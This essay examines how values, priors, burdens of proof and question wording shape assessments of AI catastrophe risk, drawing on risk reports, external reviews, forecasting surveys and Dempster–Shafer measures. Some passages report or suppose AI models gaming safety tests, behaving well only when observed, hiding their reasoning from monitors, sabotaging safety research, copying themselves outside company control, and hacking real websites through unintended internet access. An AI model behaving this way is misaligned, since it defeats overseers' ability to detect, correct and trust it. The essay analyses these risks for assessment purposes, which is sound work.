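In 2013, the German philosopher Gregor Betz used this kind of reporting to defend the value-free ideal. He argued that scientists can't avoid incomplete evidence, but they can choose which claims to make. If they are unsure of a claim, they should hedge it until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a number, say that something is possible instead of likely, or state only what follows from a certain assumption. Nobody then has to weigh the consequences of error, because the hedged claim is as secure as the facts that everyone relies on in daily life.

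Under the threshold formula, a hedged claim is robust if it is so secure that people would accept it whatever reasonable view they held of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. That is achievable on most subjects. It is harder for extinction, because some people think a missed danger would be millions of times worse than a false alarm. They might not accept a claim with a one-in-100,000 chance of error, although most people would consider it beyond reasonable doubt.

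A fully hedged claim about AI may also be of little practical use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game those tests. An assessor might be able to say no more, beyond reasonable doubt, than that a model behaved well in most of its tests and that the tests might not expose a model that behaves well only when tested. A regulator who has to decide within days whether to allow the model's release would learn very little from that.

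Betz sensibly answers that experts who don't know should tell the regulator so instead of offering a confident guess. "We can't rule it out" can even be enough for someone with a threshold of 1% to make a decision. A conditional claim can be more informative still. For example, "If this model can't hide its reasoning, we would probably have noticed any widespread misbehaviour" is much easier to establish than "this model is not misbehaving".

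But someone eventually has to judge whether the model can hide its reasoning. If the assessor hedges instead, the regulator, who usually knows less about it, has to make that judgment and still has to make a value judgment about how much evidence is enough.

### Douglas's two roles for values

Douglas rejects the value-free ideal but limits how values may influence science. She distinguishes two roles for them. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice. In an indirect role, it helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of being wrong. Douglas allows direct roles when scientists choose a research topic or reject an experiment as cruel, but only indirect ones when they decide what the evidence shows. Scientists therefore may not accept a claim because it suits their politics.

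An assessor who demands more tests of an AI model because a missed danger could kill people is using values indirectly. One who calls the model safe because the company needs the revenue, or dangerous because a scare would help to pass a law, is using them directly. The first assessor's values matter less as the evidence improves, because once the model is almost certainly safe or almost certainly dangerous, nearly every way of weighing a missed danger against a false alarm gives the same verdict. An assessor who uses values directly has a reason to stick to the same conclusion whatever the evidence shows.

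This is a sensible middle position, though it can be hard for outsiders to apply. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can keep asking for more evidence and call it caution. Requiring assessors to say in advance what would change their minds makes it easier to catch them shifting the standard later.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length about misalignment, roughly a model's pursuit of ends that a reasonable, fully informed person would find objectionable. A misaligned model might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic breaks the expected harm into three factors: how likely misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of the harm would get past the company's safeguards. It then defends eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong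 "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the company's oversight undetected. The AI commentator Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

In an earlier report, which METR reviewed in 2025, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 it concluded that its claims about misalignment supported "very low", but chose the higher rating of "low", citing both caution and increased uncertainty. Greater uncertainty can raise the expected harm, in which case "low" is a better estimate. But if Anthropic still believed the risk was very low, and chose the higher rating because it considered understating a risk worse than overstating it, then values decided the rating. Steele's argument gives reason to expect this kind of rounding, and a reader who sees only "low"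 can't tell how much Anthropic rounded up.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

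Most of this dispute is about facts. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much damage, it will probably rise as they improve. If it is low because Anthropic has trained them well and watches them closely, it should rise less. Time will help show who is right, and experiments could too. The METR team came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Someone could check this by planting misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors catch it. Mowshowitz reports that in one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back through its records. People can disagree about how bad that was, but it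 counts against the monitoring whatever their values are.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a factual criticism, but how much it matters depends on the highest probability of danger an assessor will accept. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.2%. An assessor who accepts at most 1% should treat the model as safe in the first case but not in the second. For an assessor who accepts up to 50%, the quality of the test makes no difference, because 5% was already low enough.

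The word "confidently" sets a standard of proof. Someone can consistently think that the risk is low and that the report doesn't rule out misalignment, just as a juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit. No experiment on Anthropic's monitors could show how much confidence is necessary. Anthropic mostly claimed that various bad outcomes were "unlikely" or that a risk was "low", so the reviewers partly judged it by a stricter standard than it had set for itself. That seems fair when the possible harm is a catastrophe, but it is a value judgment.

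METR's review in May separated the two issues even more clearly. It agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report to go on. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a major field. The weakness of Anthropic's argument matters because such outside evidence may not be available for the next model.

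The reviewers call the October review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Pressure from the company would have made the review kinder, so it can't easily explain the harsh parts. Possible pressure is still a reason to give slightly less weight to the agreement that risk was low.

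Mowshowitz also accepts a rating of "low", despite rejecting Anthropic's claim that its list of eight routes to disaster is sufficient. He argues that a company's success with the dangers it listed and prepared for is little evidence of how it would cope with one it hadn't foreseen. Three quite different assessments therefore agree on the rating, but only for the models that Anthropic had in July. A more capable model could make the assessors disagree, because METR's main reason for reassurance would weaken before Anthropic's did.

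### Thresholds set in advance

AI developers try to set some standards before they see the results. For example, Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

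Whether "plausible" is enough depends on what the threshold is for. A smoke alarm should go off at a fairly small chance of fire, because a missed fire does much more harm than a false alarm. If an early warning threshold works like a smoke alarm, a plausible crossing should trigger it. If crossing it would oblige the company to stop work at great expense, the company has a reason to ask for stronger evidence.

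Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they kept to it even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding excuses. He accepts that developers must be able to relax a bad rule, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt a strict one, but he wants a much higher standard for doing so, especially while a decision is pending.

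Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has bent its standard. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that much of the evidence they couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The public therefore can't check whether a different reasonable team would have reached METR's published conclusion.

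### Who has to prove what

If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective. People disagree about which of these approaches is better for AI.

If people agreed on the probability and on how bad each outcome would be, they wouldn't need a burden of proof, because the formula would always give an answer. The burden of proof matters when people can't agree on the probability, and it determines who has to find the evidence.

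Those who want developers to show that AI is safe can point out that developers create the risk, profit from it and hold most of the evidence. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could protect itself by not looking for evidence of it. Releasing a dangerous product could also cause an extinction that nobody can undo, while a company that wrongly holds back a safe product can still release it a year later.

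The best opposing argument is that no one can prove a system free of every danger. If Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, strictly requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, however safe the system was. Delay can also kill people, for instance if AI would have helped find a cure sooner, and those deaths are easy to overlook. Sunstein made a general version of this argument in a 2005 book on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action until someone has shown it to be safe. He argued that there are risks on every side, so a strong version of the principle would also forbid regulation, which nobody has shown to be safe either.

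Sunstein's argument refutes a demand for certainty but not a demand for a low probability of harm, because the threshold formula already includes the harm from a false alarm, such as any deaths from delay. Many standards also fall between proof of safety and proof of danger. An earlier version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Lawmakers later softened this to "reasonable care". Someone has to choose among such standards, and people disagree about who that should be.

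*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a recent argument about Anthropic's own position. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop by itself if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, and that a bill it had drafted for Congress would set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Under the old commitment, a lack of evidence was a reason not to go ahead, whereas under the draft bill, as Calvin reads it, a lack of evidence would be a reason not to let the government block a model.

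Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, but defended the change to its own commitments as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise safety standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier. In terms of the formula, he is arguing that false alarms do a lot of harm. If a careful company stops and less careful ones carry on, stopping reduces safety as well as costing the company money. The size of that reduction depends mostly on how competitors would respond, so two people who agree about the value of every life could still disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept its promise.

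## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be neutral?

People of any political view will accept an insurer's estimate of the probability of a car crash, because it is based on records of millions of drivers. There are no records of other civilisations that built advanced AI, so forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have to rely on analogies with past events, chains of reasoning and intuition. A forecaster's interpretive framework can affect all of these, even when everyone agrees on what counts as a catastrophe and how bad it would be.

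### The reference class problem

A forecaster usually starts with a reference class, the set of past cases that shows how often something happens. But every new case belongs to many such sets. A 20-year-old who drives a van in Leeds is a young driver, a van driver and a Leeds driver, and each group has a different accident rate. An insurer can narrow the group to young van drivers in Leeds, but then there are fewer past accidents to count. So the insurer has to judge which similarities matter.

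That judgment does little harm in car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that a different choice of past data might change an estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more for unusual political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which seemed possible in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

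To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Each also depends on a different view of what AI is. Someone who sees AI as a new technology can point out that no technology has wiped out humanity, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to record a counterexample. Someone who sees AI as a more capable species can point to the many animals that people have driven to extinction. Choosing a reference class therefore requires a view about AI, which is much of what the estimate was supposed to provide.

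### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Their contrasting example is a large asteroid impact, which is also unprecedented in human history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

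A pattern found in small AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, may not hold for large ones. People can count these incidents and study how their severity varies, as they can with small asteroids. But observing asteroids doesn't change them, whereas developers alter their models and safeguards after each incident, and the next models are more capable.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help much, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something as different as AI catastrophe. They also note that estimates in one large forecasting tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

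Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about policy, and they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. The conclusion rests partly on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also consider only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Someone who puts that burden on developers could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the numbers and conclude that nobody has shown AI development to be safe enough to continue.

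A reader who commented on the essay noticed a related problem. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

### Does refusing to give a number avoid having one?

One reply to this objection is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, makes this argument in its *FAQ*. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. Without a trustworthy model, AI Impacts thinks, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

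If a government thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm but leaves AI unrestricted, then by the threshold formula it is acting as if the probability of danger were below 1%, even if no official has written down a probability.

This reply is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. The government's choice reveals only an upper limit on the probability it assigns to catastrophe, and only to someone who knows how it weighs the two mistakes. The government might also think the danger likely but doubt that restrictions would help. Some policies are worth having at any probability in the disputed range. For example, requiring companies to report serious incidents could be sensible whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which would help even if the risk were negligible. But whether it is right to halt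 the largest training runs could well depend on where in that range the probability falls, and in that case doing nothing is as much a bet as acting.

Even these critics find rough numbers useful. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, so the highest P(doom) they would call optimistic is around 0.015%.

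### Bayes' rule and two different priors

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule tells them how to change it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before × (chance of the evidence if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if AI is safe)

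Suppose Ruth starts with a 0.1% probability that AI is dangerous and Omar starts with 20%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not.

- Ruth's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999. Her new probability is 10/1,009, or about 1%.
- Omar's odds go from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4. His new probability is 10/14, or about 71%.

They are now further apart in percentage points, even though they saw the same evidence, agreed on what it means and made no mistakes. The next table shows the effect of more evidence of the same strength.

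| Pieces of evidence | Ruth | Omar | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.96% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.996% | 1.0 |

Ruth's and Omar's probabilities end up close together, but only after five strong, independent pieces of evidence. Five news stories about one break-in would count as one piece. Omar's odds stay about 250 times as high as Ruth's throughout, because each piece of evidence multiplies both by ten. The percentages converge only because neither can go above 100%. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap in percentage points sooner, since a single finding ten times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't would bring Ruth to 0.01% and Omar to 2.4%.

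The traditional candidate for a neutral prior gives every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives catastrophe 50%, while "catastrophe, stagnation or prosperity" gives it 33%.

### Opposite readings of the same evidence

Ruth and Omar converged because they agreed about what the evidence indicated. Suppose instead that they disagree about what it indicates when a new model gets a spotless record in its safety tests. Ruth thinks a safe model is ten times more likely than a dangerous one to get such a record. Omar thinks a safe model would make a few mistakes, while a dangerous one would recognise the tests and behave perfectly, so he thinks a dangerous model is ten times more likely to get a spotless record.

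Ruth's estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and Omar's rises from 20% to 71%. If a second round of tests is also spotless and each interprets it as they did the first, Ruth's estimate falls to 0.001% and Omar's rises to 96%. Their estimates would have diverged even if they had started from the same prior. If both had begun at 20%, Ruth's would have fallen to 2.4% after the first result and Omar's would have risen to 71%.

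Both of them have used Bayes' rule correctly, and more spotless results will only widen their disagreement. They need evidence about the tests, which researchers could get by training some models to hide a harmful aim and counting how many still get a spotless record. If hardly any do, Omar has a reason to change how he reads the result. He might object that a model which developed such an aim by itself would hide it better. That could be true, but he and Ruth would then be arguing about a more specific question, and perhaps one they could test.

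### When Bayes' rule guarantees agreement

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that gives conditions under which people's opinions must merge. In outline, it requires three things:

1. Each person has a complete set of probabilities for everything they might observe, over an endless sequence of observations.
2. They see the same observations and update on them by Bayes' rule.
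3. They agree about what is impossible, in the sense that anything one of them gives a probability of zero, the other does too.

Let *P*ₙ(A) and *Q*ₙ(A) be the probabilities that the two people give to some future event A after *n* observations. The theorem says that, with probability 1 by either person's own lights, the largest difference between them over all such events shrinks to zero:

max over A of |*P*ₙ(A) − *Q*ₙ(A)| → 0 as *n* → ∞

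(Strictly, this should be the least upper bound, since there may be no single largest difference.)

Objectivists can take some comfort from this, because the two people may begin with very different priors and never have to discuss them. But the third condition excludes anyone who is certain. A person who gives danger a probability of zero will keep it at zero after any amount of evidence, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The theorem also gives no time limit for reaching agreement, and a regulator can't wait for an endless sequence of observations.

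The theorem is also limited because it only makes opinions merge about what people will observe. Suppose Ruth expects spotless records in 50% of tests if a company's models are safe and in 5% if they are dangerous, and Omar expects the reverse. Over a long series of tests, half the records are spotless. Ruth and Omar meet all three conditions, and they come to agree that the next record has a 50% chance of being spotless. But by then Ruth is almost certain that the models are safe, and Omar is almost certain that they are dangerous. The theorem would lead them to agree about the danger only if it eventually had effects they could both observe, and they could not update on extinction because neither would be alive.

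### Steps to disaster and routes to survival

Many forecasters try to improve on intuition by breaking a large question into smaller ones. The best-known attempt for AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied the probabilities of six steps to a catastrophe by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, can plan and understand their strategic situation (65%).
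2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

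The product is about 5%. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, and the 5% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, work in the other direction. They ask how humanity might survive and identify four routes. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the necessary research. In "alignment", extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying us, and in "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system that has that goal. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues give these examples, in which each route's chance of success assumes that the routes above it have failed:

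| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each route nine times the pessimist's chance of success, which multiplies out to a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

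The direction matters because people tend to give low probabilities to claims that sound speculative. Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six steps a 10% chance would put the risk at one in a million. If the same person gave each survival story a 10% chance, they would put the risk at 66%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the burden of proof to those who doubt the risk. For example, a person who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful has to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. A sceptic can reply that anyone who multiplies six steps has to give them an average probability of about 61% to reach a 5% risk.

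Some of the difference between the two approaches comes from asking different questions. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and he counts only catastrophes from AI systems that seek power. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and include misuse of AI by terrorists. On a single well-defined question, a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer in either direction, so an assessor can try both and reconsider any inputs that clash. Carlsmith tried several versions of his argument, including one with only three premises, which also came to about 5%. He doubted that this did much to remove framing effects, since he was used to thinking with the original six premises, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

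Omissions also bias the two figures in opposite directions. Carlsmith's method counts an unlisted route to disaster as survival, which makes his figure too low, while Cappelen and colleagues' method counts an unlisted route to survival as destruction, which makes theirs too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised the second problem, suggesting that aligned AI systems might keep misaligned ones in check. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add this as a fifth story and accept that in principle their method gives only an upper limit on the probability of destruction. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%.

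They doubt that they have missed much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away. But hosts know these reasons from many earlier parties, and the lack of a similar reference class for AI weakens the comparison.

Breaking the question into parts shows where two people disagree, but the answer still depends on who supplies the inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses one four-part formula to produce scenarios that range from 0.01%, close to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view, to 73%, close to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's.

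### How the wording of a question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best measurements of how wording affects forecasts. In autumn 2023, a team led by AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The team randomly assigned respondents different wordings, so that any large difference in the answers would come from the wording rather than from who answered.

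Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

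Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about occupations differed from answers about tasks. Respondents might have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or imagined companies actually replacing their workers, although the instructions were to consider only whether this was feasible. Those asked about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

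A smaller change also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first version and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight because they could not tell which was more accurate. That procedure is fair, but the 2047 estimate depends partly on it.

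Questions about extinction were less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts reports that three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. The highest median came from the version that counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, even though these should be no more likely than AI catastrophes in general. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the narrower question may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

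The format of the answer can matter far more. In a survey by another team, some people read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts notes that only one study has found this effect, and that a person who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would probably have said 0% or 1%, not 5%. Even if the effect is real, it is unclear which format gets closer to the truth, because the lightning example might make answers too low and percentages might make them too high.

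AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024 but had not released the results when it described its methods in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts, although it put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. AI has since advanced much faster than most 2023 respondents expected, so their dates are more useful for showing how question wording affects answers than for predicting the future.

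Newer panels have also had problems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts and others. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario had come true. An expert could answer 23% while being sure that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. After a reader pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results.

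The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes another round, in which the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The definition left out physical work and allowed the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. That standard is easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply", yet the date is three years later than the one from 2023. The two surveys asked different people and combined their answers differently, so the later date does not show that AI had slowed down.

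### Belief and Plausibility

The difficulty may come partly from asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability describes randomness well but ignorance poorly, and that ignorance dominates questions about AI catastrophe. Lohn proposes two further measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

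Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

- One face in six definitely has a star, so the **Belief** in a star is 1/6, or 17%. Belief measures the evidence in favour.
- Two faces in six definitely don't, so the **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6, or 67%. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against.
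- One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of its **probability** is 1/3, or 33%.

Lohn applies this to AI by splitting an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1. *C* is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, *N* is certainty that there won't, and *I* is ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts who both report a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean very different things:

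| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert with no ignorance thinks they understand the situation, as if they had seen every face of a die and a quarter of them showed a catastrophe. The expert with 99.6% ignorance has almost no evidence either way, and their 25% comes from the ratio between two tiny numbers. A government should respond differently to the two because more research could greatly change the second expert's estimate, while the first expert has nothing left to learn until the outcome is known.

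The second row also shows how much a probability can depend on how one treats ignorance. Lohn's formula assumes in effect that the unknown part resembles the known part. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give 49.9% instead of 25%. The same method would give 42% instead of 33% for the die. Both ways of dividing the ignorance are assumptions rather than findings about AI or the die.

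Defenders of probability can reply that experts can already show how little they know by reporting a wide range of possible values, with a weight on each. Lohn accepts that such ranges improve on a single number but thinks they usually impose a distribution whose shape nobody can justify.

Belief and Plausibility have a similar weakness when analysts combine several opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule discards the cases where the experts contradict each other and rescales the others, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility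 of 32%. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that these methods can produce such varied and sometimes strange results.

The measures don't remove the earlier choices either. Before giving a value to *C*, an expert has to define catastrophe and decide whether the extinction of less intelligent species is evidence about AI, which is the reference class problem again. Lohn admits that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability, because they have had less practice. A government also has to decide which number to act on. If Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, a government that waits for evidence of danger will do far less than one that waits for evidence of safety.

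The method can show where a disagreement lies. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, which put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and 25%. Their opinions could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], respectively. In that case both groups would have had the same Belief in extinction, and their 250-fold disagreement would have been entirely about how strong the evidence against it was and how much they didn't know. The reasons the groups gave suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

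## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

Experts' estimates of P(doom) run from almost zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has put his estimate below 1%.

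Some of this spread exists because many of the experts give no date and they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Hinton may even have two figures. The same list gives his as 10–20%, while *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts his independent assessment above 50%. Both figures can be right if he lowers his own estimate out of respect for colleagues who worry less. Clearer definitions might narrow the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy but are unlikely to close it, because the two also disagree about how AI will develop.

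### Five kinds of disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, by the organisation researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), sorts disagreements about AI into five kinds because each calls for a different remedy.

| Kind | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | Is AI already replacing office workers? | Collecting data |
| Forecasts | Will AI capabilities grow gradually? | Evidence that builds up over time |
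| Causes | Does making AI more useful also make it safer? | Research and critical tests |
| Definitions | If our descendants become machines, is humanity extinct? | Translation between the two usages |
| Values | Is greater safety worth a delay in new medicines? | Negotiation, or an appeal to values the other side already holds |

These remedies have limits when the subject is extinction. Waiting will show whether AI capabilities grow gradually, but nobody can wait to see whether humanity dies out and then act on the answer. Experiments on today's models may not reveal the behavior of much more capable ones. Translation sometimes uncovers a dispute about values, such as whether stagnation is an existential catastrophe.

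### Eight years of interviews

To find out which kinds of disagreement matter most, Koçak and colleagues turned to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology executives and writers. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models did most of the work, in four steps:

1. They summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
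2. They broke each guest's case into conclusions and premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. They also filled in premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions, and about three-quarters of them depended on at least one unstated premise.
3. They paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different person. If nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, they looked for the premises that clashed and sorted the clashes into the same five kinds.
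4. They decided which clashes were roots. A clash is derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers had settled another one, and it is a root if it wouldn't. For example, a dispute about whether truck drivers need retraining may be derivative of a dispute about whether trucks will soon drive themselves.

Two models, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, did each task separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

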